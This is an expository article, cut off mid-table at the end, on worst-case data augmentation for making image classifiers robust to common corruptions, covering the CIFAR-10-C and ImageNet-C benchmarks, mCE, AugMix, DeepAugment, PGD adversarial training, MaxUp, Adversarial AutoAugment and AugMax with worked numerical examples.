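# Worst-case data augmentation for robustness to common image corruptions

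## Corruption benchmarks, random augmentation and adversarial training

Worst-case data augmentation is a family of methods for training image classifiers to keep working on degraded images. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image a probability for each class on a fixed list. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, which grows as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Data augmentation alters the images during training, for example by flipping or cropping them, but keeps their labels. Random augmentation draws these alterations from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the classifier. Worst-case augmentation instead searches an allowed set of alterations before each update for one that raises the loss, then trains the classifier on the resulting image.

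Common corruptions are changes such as noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression that leave an image's label intact and are not designed to fool a model. They greatly reduce accuracy. In *AugMax*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used standard training on the ImageNet photo collection for a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. It correctly classified 69.8% of clean test images and 30.9% of corrupted ones.

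### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Most of the evidence comes from two test sets that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet has about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, which networks usually receive at 224 × 224 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich left the training images unchanged and applied 15 types of corruption to the held-out images, each at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted versions of each image. They also made one extra type of corruption per group for researchers to tune their settings on.

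| Group | Test corruptions | Spare corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Saturation |

The spare corruptions exist because researchers are not supposed to train on the 15 test corruptions, and should say so clearly if they did. They may train on other distortions, such as uniform noise. Earlier experiments had shown that a network fine-tuned on one kind of blur does not necessarily handle another, so a good score on a corruption used in training is weak evidence of how the network will handle new ones. The rule bans the test corruptions by name, but researchers still dispute whether a permitted augmentation can cover similar distortions.

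What the benchmark measures is an average. For a classifier $f$, with images $x$ and labels $y$ from a data distribution $D$ and corruptions $c$ from a set $C$, Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\,\big],$$

the accuracy to expect when the corruption comes along at random. They contrast this with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the most damaging small change that an attacker can tailor to the classifier. So worst-case augmentation trains for one quantity while the benchmark scores another, and it is not obvious in advance that the first should improve the second.

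### Corruption accuracy and the two kinds of mCE

$E_{s,c}$ is a classifier's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Corruption accuracy is the share of correct answers averaged over all 15 corruption types and five severities. On CIFAR-10-C, papers usually report the mean corruption error (mCE) as the plain average of the $E_{s,c}$, which equals 100% minus the corruption accuracy.

On ImageNet-C the same abbreviation stands for something else. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

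$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c .$$

In an invented example with only two corruptions, a classifier's error rates on brightness are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40%, from mildest to most severe. These add up to 150 and AlexNet's add up to 250, so the classifier's corruption error for brightness is 150/250, or 60%. On Gaussian noise, the classifier's error rates add up to 300 and AlexNet's to 400, so its corruption error is 75%. The mCE is the mean of the two, 67.5%, although the classifier gets only 45% of the corrupted images wrong (450 divided by the ten conditions).

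An ImageNet-C mCE of 100 therefore means that a model is as bad as AlexNet, and worse models score above 100. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a plain average error of 69.1% and an mCE of 87.5. Across the models in their comparison, lowering mCE by one point corresponds to a gain of a little over 0.8 percentage points in corruption accuracy, so a half-point improvement in mCE is a gain of only about 0.4 percentage points.

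### AugMix

Two random augmentations are the baselines that any worst-case search has to beat. The earlier one, *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019), is built from simple image edits such as rotating, translating and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It takes these operations from an existing collection but leaves out contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out a patch), because they might overlap with the test corruptions. It also uses no noise or blur.

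1. Build three chains of operations in parallel. Each chain has one to three randomly chosen operations, and each operation with an adjustable strength gets a random one.
2. Apply every chain separately to the original image, which gives three altered images.
3. Draw three random mixing weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that are non-negative and sum to one, from a Dirichlet distribution (in the default setting, every such triple is equally likely). Average the altered images pixel by pixel with these weights to get $x_{\text{aug}}$.
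4. Draw a random number $m$ between 0 and 1 and blend the original back in: $x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.

With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and $m = 0.4$, the final image is 40% original, and the three chains contribute 30%, 18% and 12%. Averaging several short chains with some of the original creates variety while keeping the image closer to the original photograph than stacking more operations on top of each other would. Stacking also creates variety, but it soon degrades the image until it no longer looks like something a camera would produce.

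The other half of the method is a consistency loss. The program makes two independent AugMix versions of each image and runs all three through the classifier, which returns three lists of class probabilities: $p_0$ for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the altered versions. With $M=(p_0+p_1+p_2)/3$ as their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\big),$$

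where $\mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p(k)\log\frac{p(k)}{M(k)}$, summed over the classes $k$, measures how far a list $p$ lies from the average. It is zero when the classifier gives the same answer all three times. Suppose there are two classes, and the classifier puts 90% on the first class for the original and for one altered version but only 30% for the other. The average is then 70%, and the divergence comes to about 0.19 (with natural logarithms). Training minimises the ordinary classification loss on the clean image plus $\lambda$ times this divergence, where $\lambda$ sets the balance. The altered images never meet the label directly. They only push the classifier towards giving the same answer as before.

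On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix cut the average error of a ResNeXt-29 network from 27.5% to 10.9%. (When Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, quote an mCE of 10.90% for AugMix, they are using the plain convention.) Hendrycks and colleagues also took the method apart on a different network, a Wide ResNet, whose error started at 26.9%:

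| Training on CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% |
| One random chain per image | 17.0% |
| One random chain, with consistency loss | 14.7% |
| Mixed chains, no consistency loss | 13.1% |
| Mixed chains, with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% |

Most of the gain comes from random variety alone, but the consistency loss adds about two points by itself. A new method built on AugMix that changes the loss as well as the images can therefore gain a couple of points even if its search contributes nothing.

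The AugMix experiments also include an early comparison of searched and random augmentation. AutoAugment searches for a policy, a set of augmentations tuned for performance on a given task. With the overlapping operations removed, a Wide ResNet trained with the tuned policy had 23.9% error on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 17.0% for random chains. On ImageNet-C the tuned policy did better, with an mCE of 72.7 compared with 76.1 for randomly sampled policies. These results show that a searched augmentation can lose to a random one, and that the outcome can depend on the dataset. They don't settle anything about worst-case augmentation, because AutoAugment doesn't search for images the classifier gets wrong.

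### DeepAugment

DeepAugment uses other neural networks to distort images. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) used two image-to-image networks. EDSR sharpens low-resolution images, and CAE compresses an image and reconstructs it. Normally, each returns something close to a cleaned-up copy of its input, but DeepAugment deliberately breaks the networks so that they distort the image.

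It does this with hand-written rules. Some rules change the network's weights by setting some to zero, flipping their signs or transposing them. Others change the activations, the intermediate signals that pass from layer to layer, by negating a random part of the signal, flipping it or sending it through an extra non-linear function. For each image, the program applies a random subset of these rules. In the published pseudocode, it redraws the weight distortions with a probability of 5% per image. The resulting image still shows recognisably the same object, but with strange textures, colours and smears that no rotation or translation could produce. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they did not choose the rules carefully, and a variant using untrained networks with random weights did about as well on a separate test set of paintings, toys and other renditions.

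The program passes the whole training set through both networks once and saves the results. The classifier then trains on the clean images and the two distorted copies. The same saved images can be used to train any classifier, so reusing DeepAugment takes little extra compute. A search for hard images can't rely on a saved set, because an image that is hard for the classifier now may be easy after a thousand more updates, and the program has to keep looking for new ones.

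Training with images from both networks also works better than using either set alone. A ResNet-50 reached an mCE of 60.4 on ImageNet-C with both sets, compared with 64.0 with the EDSR images alone and 67.0 with the CAE images alone. The gains varied by corruption, with the corruption error falling from 80 to 49 on Gaussian noise but only from 80 to 76 on zoom blur.

### Adversarial training

The search half of the story comes from research on attacks. An adversarial example is an image with a change so small that a person may not notice it, computed specifically to make the classifier fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the defence as a min-max problem:

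$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $L$ for the loss, $\delta$ for the change to the image and $S$ for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximisation searches for the change that gives the highest loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Usually $S$ contains every change that alters each pixel value by at most a fixed radius $\varepsilon$, often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

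Nobody can try all the changes in $S$, so the search follows the slope of the loss. The standard procedure is projected gradient ascent on the loss, known as PGD because the literature speaks of "descent" on the negative loss. It starts from a random point inside $S$ and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. Each pixel moves by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to the nearest permitted value. For example, with a radius of 8, a pixel with an original value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

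Adversarial training takes more computation than normal training because each search step needs a gradient. Computing the gradient means running the image forward through the whole network and then working backwards from the loss to the pixels, which is about as much work as an ordinary training update. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10, so with the update itself, each batch of images needed eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that a single-step search only doubles the computation. At large radii, however, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained this way learned to handle the narrow set of images the single step produced but still had no defence against PGD.

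The longer search seems to work well for small pixel changes. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and got nearly the same final loss every time, so a gradient-based search probably could not easily find a much worse image. This evidence covers only small pixel changes and may not apply to a search over mixing weights or the weights of an image generator.

None of this was meant for fog or JPEG compression, and at first it looked useless there. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet-C in 2020, all with a ResNet-50:

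| Training | Clean error | ImageNet-C mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 76.7 |
| Adversarial training, radius 4/255 | 46.2% | 94.0 |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 60.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 53.6 |

Adversarial training nearly doubled the error on clean images, and on fog and contrast the network did worse than AlexNet. But the comparison put adversarial training at a disadvantage, because the network was an existing model built to resist attacks. Kireev and colleagues later objected that such comparisons never adjusted the perturbation radius, and found that training with a much smaller radius helps on CIFAR-10-C.

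Comparing mCE scores across papers can be misleading. AugMix scores 65.3 in these figures and 68.4 in its own paper, where the standard ResNet-50 scores 80.6 instead of 76.7. A different training setup can change mCE by three or four points, which is more than the reported gains of some worst-case methods.

### Combining the two

Wang and colleagues compare random augmentation and adversarial training in terms of diversity and hardness. AugMix and DeepAugment produce a wide range of alterations without checking whether they are hard for the classifier. PGD finds very hard images, but they are all rather alike. Calian and colleagues draw a similar distinction between defences that work on average over a distribution of corruptions and defences against the worst case. Both groups try to combine the two approaches by keeping a random augmentation but replacing one of its random draws with a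 search for a value that makes the image hard to classify. That value could be the mixing weights in AugMix or the distortion of the generator's weights in DeepAugment.

A fair test of whether adversarial search improves on random augmentation compares it with a random control, which uses the same augmentation, loss, network and tuning but replaces the search with random draws. Beating a standard ResNet-50 does not show that the search helps, since random augmentation already does that by more than twenty points of mCE. The search also uses extra computing time, so a compute-matched comparison gives the control the same amount to spend on more training or more varied images. This extra time can be modest. Wang and colleagues put the training time of their method at about one and a half times AugMix's, compared with roughly ten times for ordinary adversarial training.

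## What the worst case over augmentations means

Random and worst-case augmentation can use exactly the same alterations and still train a classifier for different things. Let $a$ be one alteration, such as a particular rotation or set of mixing weights. Let $S$ be the set of allowed alterations and $P$ a probability distribution over that set. Random augmentation minimises the expected loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\,L(\theta,a(x),y)\Big].$$

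Worst-case augmentation replaces the inner average with a maximum:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{a\in S}L(\theta,a(x),y)\Big].$$

A classifier with low expected loss does well on the alterations $P$ usually produces, but it may still fail on rare ones, or do badly if later corruptions follow a different distribution. A low worst-case loss means that the loss is low on every alteration in $S$. The average loss under any distribution over $S$ is then also low, since an average can't exceed a maximum. This is useful because nobody knows how often a classifier will encounter each kind of corruption.

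The guarantee only helps if the worst-case loss gets low. Calian and colleagues prove that if the allowed set covers the future corruptions, the average loss on those corruptions goes to zero when the worst-case loss does. But they prove the same for an idealised DeepAugment, which trains on random draws. Both methods therefore succeed with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so the theory is no reason to prefer searching for the worst case.

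Real classifiers always make some errors, so the average and worst-case objectives can rank them differently. In an invented example with 100 equally likely alterations, classifier A gets every image right under 99 of them and every image wrong under the remaining one. Classifier B gets the same 80% of images right under all 100 alterations and the other 20% always wrong. A's average error is 1%, but its worst-case error is 100%, because it misclassifies every image under one alteration. B's error is 20% on both measures. B is therefore better on the worst-case objective, although A scores 19 points higher on a benchmark that averages over corruptions.

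Some objectives fall between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) argues that worst-case training treats all perturbations alike and so tends to overcompensate for rare events. Its alternative counts an image as a success if the classifier is right on at least a share $1-\rho$ of the perturbations. With $\rho$ at 5%, A succeeds on every image and B on 80% of them.

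Another option is to replace the maximum with an $L^q$ norm, $(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}[L^q])^{1/q}$, which equals the average at $q=1$ and approaches the worst case as $q$ grows. If the loss counts errors, A scores 10% at $q=2$ and 21.5% at $q=3$, while B stays at 20%, so a small change in $q$ reverses the ranking. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that $q$ has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier, which makes $q$ hard to choose.

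### Three choices in designing the search

Researchers call the search procedure the adversary. Its designer has to decide what it may change, whether it treats each image separately, and how it searches for a high loss.

How bad the worst case can get depends on what the adversary may change, and giving it more freedom can make a model less robust than standard training does. Wang and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100-C, which applies the same corruptions to a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10. AugMix, which draws everything at random, reached a corruption accuracy of 62.7%. When the adversary controlled both the strength of the image operations and the mixing weights, accuracy fell to 38.7%, below the 48.5% of standard training with no special augmentation.

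An adversary that treats each image separately is stronger than one that must choose a single alteration for the whole dataset:

$$\max_{a\in S}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,a(x),y)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{a\in S}L(\theta,a(x),y)\Big].$$

Suppose rotation fools the classifier on half the images and darkening fools it on the other half. A per-image adversary rotates the first half and darkens the second, causing 100% error. A shared adversary has to pick one transformation for all the images, so it causes 50% error. A shared adversary could also choose the parameters of a distribution, such as the mean and variance of random noise, from which each image's noise is drawn.

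There are three common ways to search for the worst case. The simplest is to draw several random alterations and keep the one with the highest loss. The second is gradient ascent, as in PGD, which works only for continuous quantities such as mixing weights, not for discrete choices such as whether to rotate or posterise. The third handles discrete choices by using a second network that learns by trial and error which alterations raise the loss.

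| Method | What the adversary changes | Acts on | How it searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Pixel values | Each image | Gradient ascent |
| MaxUp | Choice among random copies | Each image | Highest loss of several draws |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | Image operations and their strengths | Whole dataset | Trained policy network |
| AugMax (Wang and colleagues) | Mixing weights | Each image | Gradient ascent |
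| AdversarialAugment (Calian and colleagues) | Weights of an image generator | Each image | Gradient ascent |

### MaxUp: the hardest of several random copies

Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020) describe the simplest of these adversaries in *MaxUp*, which works on top of any existing random augmentation:

1. Make $m$ random copies of each training image.
2. Run them all through the classifier and record their losses.
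3. Update the classifier using only the copy with the highest loss.

With $m=1$ this is ordinary random augmentation. As $m$ grows, it approaches the worst case over everything the augmentation can produce. The extra computation is $m$ forward passes per image, since only the hardest copy needs a backward pass.

How close it gets depends on how rare the failures are. Let $p$ be the fraction of alterations that fool the classifier on a given image, a quantity that *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) uses to define softer versions of the worst case. The chance that at least one of $k$ random draws finds a failure is

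$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p=0.1$, ten random draws have a 65% chance of finding a failure. With $p=0.01$, the chance is less than 10%, and reaching 65% takes about 105 draws. Random draws are good enough for common failures, so a guided search helps most with rare ones, provided the gradient leads to them.

Classifier A has $p=0.01$ on every image. Its error is 3.9% on the hardest of four copies and 9.6% on the hardest of ten. A scores worse than B only with 23 or more copies. Gong and colleagues mostly use four or ten, so on rare failures like these MaxUp is much closer to average-case training than to the true worst case.

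They also worked out what MaxUp does when the augmentation is a little Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le m}L(x'_i)\Big]\approx L(x)+c_m\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_2,$$

where $x'_i$ are the noisy copies and $c_m$ grows like $\sqrt{\log m}$. In this approximation, noise raises the loss as often as it lowers it, so the effect cancels if training averages over the copies. Picking the maximum keeps only the upward side. MaxUp therefore penalises a steep loss, which encourages the classifier to change its answer less when the image changes slightly.

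The formula also shows that the search is mild. The constant $c_m$ is about 1.5 for ten copies and 2.5 for a hundred. A CIFAR image has 3,072 pixel values, so a typical noise vector has length $\sqrt{3072}\,\sigma$, or about $55\sigma$. In the same approximation, moving that distance along the gradient would raise the loss by about $55\,\sigma\|\nabla_xL\|$, 36 times as much as the worst of ten random draws. The gap is this large because almost every random direction in a space with so many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the gradient. With only three mixing weights to search, random draws should get much closer to the maximum.

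MaxUp did improve accuracy on clean images. Gong and colleagues varied $m$ on CIFAR-100, using Cutout as the random augmentation:

| Copies per image | ResNet-110 | Wide ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random control) | 73.6% | 81.6% |
| 4 | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| 20 | 74.4% | 82.4% |

The smaller network does worse with twenty copies than with four, so choosing the worst of more copies does not always help. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 78.9% accuracy, compared with 78.6% for CutMix, which pastes patches from one training image into another. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained network for 20 epochs to get this result, so the extra training may explain part of the small gain if the CutMix baseline did not get the same.

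The compared methods also use different amounts of compute. In the conference version of *MaxUp*, Gong, Ren and colleagues (2021) measured 5.2 hours per ImageNet epoch for MaxUp and 3.6 for the random control. Using low-resolution copies to choose the hardest image cut MaxUp's time to 4.4 hours with the same accuracy.

Neither version reports results on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C. The nearest test measures certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of images on which a noise-averaged classifier is provably correct under any pixel change up to a given size. At the smallest size, MaxUp with Gaussian noise and a PGD-based method both reached 74%, and plain Gaussian augmentation reached 60%. At the largest, MaxUp reached 15%, the PGD-based method 12% and plain Gaussian augmentation 4%. Gong and colleagues tried up to 150 copies per image in this test, far more than in their other experiments. The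 results show that random draws can match gradient ascent when the test itself involves random noise.

### Adversarial AutoAugment: a trained adversary

*Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) keeps changing the augmentation policy while the classifier trains, whereas AutoAugment fixes its policy before the final training run. A small recurrent network generates the policies, each made of five pairs of image operations. Each operation is one of 16 types at one of ten strengths, so there are about $10^{22}$ possible policies.

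1. At the start of each epoch, or pass through the training data, the policy network samples eight policies.
2. The program applies all eight to every batch, and the classifier trains on all eight versions.
3. The program keeps a running average of the loss under each policy.
4. At the end of the epoch, a learning rule called REINFORCE adjusts the policy network so that policies with high losses become more likely.

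REINFORCE uses only the losses, so it works even though the program can't compute a gradient through the image operations. The search adds almost no computation because the classifier has to compute those losses anyway. But training on eight copies takes a lot of computation. A ResNet-50 on ImageNet took 1,280 GPU hours, compared with 160 for AutoAugment's final training run, which came after a search that took 15,000.

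Zhang and colleagues included a random control with the same number of copies. Their results for a ResNet-50 on clean ImageNet images were:

| Augmentation | Copies per image | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 23.7% |
| Standard | 8 | 22.7% |
| Random policies | 8 | 21.7% |
| Adversarial policies | 8 | 20.6% |

The total improvement is 3.1 points, and about 1.1 of it comes from replacing random policies with adversarial ones. The first point of improvement also includes the effect of a change in the learning-rate schedule. The last two rows use nearly the same compute, so the 1.1-point gain is good evidence that the policy network improves clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not test robustness to corruptions. Their operations include contrast and brightness changes, which overlap with the test corruptions, so a good ImageNet-C score would have been hard to interpret.

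It is less clear that the gain comes from hard images. Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021) replaced the policy network with an exact search in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*. They used a somewhat smaller search space, measured every policy's loss on the entire training set after each epoch, and picked the policy with the highest loss. With one augmented copy per image, a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 scored 96.8% with Cutout alone, 97.3% with random policies, and 95.7% with the exact worst case.

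The exact search used the highest strengths 77% of the time, and more than half of its choices were rotation, inversion or brightness. Adversarial AutoAugment used those strengths less than 30% of the time and chose among the operations almost evenly. Blaas and colleagues also prove that if a policy network maximised the average loss, it would put all its probability on one policy, unless several tied for worst. Adversarial AutoAugment's network clearly doesn't do this, and they suspect the method works because the network stays fairly random and increases the difficulty gradually.

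That remains a conjecture. The easy-to-hard schedules that Blaas and colleagues built beat the Cutout baseline but not random policies. A schedule that returned to easy images at the end did slightly better than random on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The extra point that Zhang and colleagues found therefore still has no settled explanation. The exact search also used a shared adversary, which leaves very little variety within an epoch. A per-image search might not have failed in the same way.

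### The argument for worst-case training

The argument for using these methods against common corruptions depends on four assumptions, any of which can fail. The alterations must keep the label, the search must find hard cases, those cases must resemble future corruptions, and the classifier must learn them without getting worse on easier images.

A search for the worst-case augmentation can make labels wrong, because destroying the object is an easy way to raise the loss. Wei (2020) argues in *Circumventing Outliers of AutoAugment with Knowledge Distillation* that even AutoAugment can remove the details that identify an object, so that the original label is no longer the best target. Wei's remedy is to train partly on a teacher network's predictions. Random augmentation occasionally produces such images, but an adversarial search favors them. Calian and colleagues give the extreme example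 of a simple image generator that produces a blank image when all its weights are changed to zero. They therefore limit the size of the weight changes. Such limits need tuning, and the random control should get the same tuning.

Finding hard cases is also less certain than the word "worst" suggests. Ten random copies will usually miss a failure that affects 1% of alterations, and a policy network updated once per epoch always relies on losses from a slightly older classifier. Yet MaxUp and Adversarial AutoAugment both improve clean accuracy with these weak searches, while the exact search of Blaas and colleagues lowers it. A moderate increase in difficulty seems to help more than the true maximum, which is hard to reconcile with an argument based on the worst case.

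Searching for the images that are hardest for a classifier doesn't guarantee that they resemble the corruptions it will meet later. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) compares several training methods on CIFAR-10-C, with mCE scaled so that a normally trained network scores 100. Adversarial training on pixel changes scored 108, worse than no defence, while Gaussian noise scored 98 and AutoAugment 64. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found that performance on a corruption correlates strongly with its similarity to the training augmentations. Several recent augmentations did much worse on new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. However, Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training within a tiny radius made networks robust to changes well beyond it, so the resemblance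 may not have to be close.

Hard images also take up some of the classifier's limited capacity. Blaas and colleagues found that their exact adversary overfit the training data, and suggest that the extreme alterations moved the training images too far from real ones. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* warns that a worst-case adversary may be too strong and unnatural, especially when there are many dimensions to search. Keeping clean images in the loss or limiting the radius can reduce these problems, but both make training less of a worst-case problem.

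Even if all four premises hold, guided search may improve benchmark scores only slightly, because CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C measure average error. Suppose an alteration makes up 1% of the random draws and always causes a misclassification. Eliminating those errors improves the average by at most one percentage point if the test corruptions follow the same distribution. Guided search therefore has its biggest advantage over random draws on rare failures, which affect the average least. The gain could be larger if the test distribution is different. The same alteration might resemble one of the 15 test corruptions, each of which accounts for 6.7% of the score. A search that fixes it could then gain several points that random augmentation would mostly miss.

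## Searching over mixing weights: AugMax

AugMax keeps AugMix's random image operations but replaces the random mixing with a search. For each training image, it draws three random chains of operations, then looks for a mixture of the results that raises the classifier's loss. Wang and colleagues wanted the random operations to make the training images more diverse and the searched mixture to make them harder to classify.

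AugMax searches over only three free parameters. Two are mixing weights, since the three weights must sum to one, and the other is the share of the original image in the blend. By comparison, PGD on a CIFAR image searches over 3,072 pixel values.

### How the search works

1. Draw three random chains of operations and apply each one to the original image $x$, which gives three altered images $x_1,x_2,x_3$.
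2. Choose starting values for the blend $m$ and for three unrestricted numbers $p_1,p_2,p_3$, which determine the mixing weights.
3. Mix the images and run the result through the classifier.
4. Compute how the loss changes with $m$ and with each $p_i$, and move all four numbers a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the classifier gets the image wrong or the program reaches its limit on steps.

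In AugMix's notation, the mixed image is

$$x^*=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,x_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{p_i}}{e^{p_1}+e^{p_2}+e^{p_3}}.$$

The second formula is the softmax function, which turns any three numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Because the search changes $p$ instead of $w$, the weights are valid after every step. The program only has to keep $m$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose all three $p_i$ start at zero, so that each chain has a weight of one third, and the loss has slopes $g=(0.2,\,1.0,\,0.4)$ with respect to the three weights. All three slopes are positive, but the weights can't all grow at once. What matters is how each slope compares with the weighted average, which is 0.533 here:

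$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_i}=w_i\Big(g_i-\sum_j w_jg_j\Big).$$

This gives slopes of −0.111, 0.156 and −0.044 with respect to the $p_i$. With a step size of 0.1, plain gradient ascent changes the weights to about 0.330, 0.339 and 0.332, which would hardly alter the image.

The algorithm in the paper's appendix uses only the sign of each slope, as PGD does. After one step, the $p_i$ move to −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and the weights become 0.310, 0.379 and 0.310. If the signs stay the same, the second chain has 58% of the weight after five steps and 79% after ten. Wang and colleagues report the number of steps inconsistently. The main text gives ten or five depending on the experiment, the appendix gives five throughout, and the example commands published with their code use ten on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

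A search this short can't change the mixing weights much. Each step changes the gap between two of the $p_i$ by at most 0.2, so the ratio between two weights can change by a factor of at most 2.7 in five steps and 7.4 in ten. In this example, five steps give the second chain 58% of the total weight and ten steps give it 79%. AugMix's default random weights give it at least 58% in 18% of draws and at least 79% in 4.5% of draws. The best of ten random draws therefore has an 86% chance of weighting the second chain at least as heavily as five gradient steps do, and a 37% chance of matching ten steps. Picking the hardest of ten AugMix images, as MaxUp would, needs no gradients and should come close to AugMax's search.

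Stopping at the first mistake comes from *friendly adversarial training*, which *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced for pixel attacks. A full PGD search can push an image so far that it lands among images of another class, and training is difficult when classes are mixed this way. Stopping early avoids this and saves many backward passes. Most of the search steps then go to images the classifier still gets right.

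There may be another reason to stop the search over mixing weights early. If the loss kept rising towards the second chain, the worst case would be an image with all the weight on that chain and none on the original image. In the AugMix ablation, training on a single random chain like this produced a less robust classifier than training on a mixture. AugMax may work partly because its search usually stops before reaching that point.

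### The training loss and the two kinds of normalisation

After the search produces an image, the classifier trains on a loss with the same two parts as AugMix's, a classification loss plus $\lambda$ times a consistency loss. The consistency loss now encourages the classifier to make the same prediction for the searched image as for the original. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 12 on ImageNet and to 10 almost everywhere else, but to 1 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

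They also changed the network, because AugMax makes the training images so varied that learning becomes harder. The change concerns batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales the signals inside a network. For each channel (one of the feature maps that a layer computes), it subtracts the mean $\mu$ over the current batch of images, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

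$$\hat z=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

Suppose a channel averages 2 on ordinary images and 6 on heavily altered ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, the mean is 4, so batch normalisation leaves the ordinary images centred below zero and the altered ones above it. At test time, the layer uses a running average of the training statistics, so it still subtracts 4 even when all the images are ordinary.

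Dual batch normalisation (DuBN) gives the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for the adversarial images and one for the rest, while all other weights are shared. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) introduced the idea for pixel attacks. The second set adds few parameters, about 0.5% for the large network EfficientNet-B7, and is discarded after training. AugMax also uses only the main set at test time, so the images found by its search influence the final classifier indirectly, through the shared weights and the consistency loss.

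Wang and colleagues also proposed Dual-Batch-and-Instance Normalization (DuBIN), which adds instance normalisation alongside DuBN. Instance normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each image. This suits AugMax because two searched images in the same batch can differ greatly. For example, one may be mostly a rotated copy and the other mostly a posterised one. DuBN doesn't account for these differences because it only separates ordinary images from searched ones.

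Instance normalisation could also help with corruptions directly. If fog or low contrast halves every value in a channel, dividing by that image's standard deviation cancels the change. DuBIN may therefore make a classifier more robust even without a search, so a comparison of AugMax with AugMix needs to use DuBIN in both networks.

The usual explanation for DuBN has also come into question. The original argument was that clean and adversarial images have different statistics, and that mixing the two spoils the normalisation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, separated the two things that DuBN duplicates: the statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the learned parameters $\gamma$ and $\beta$. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean and PGD images from CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks:

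| What the network has two sets of | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 |
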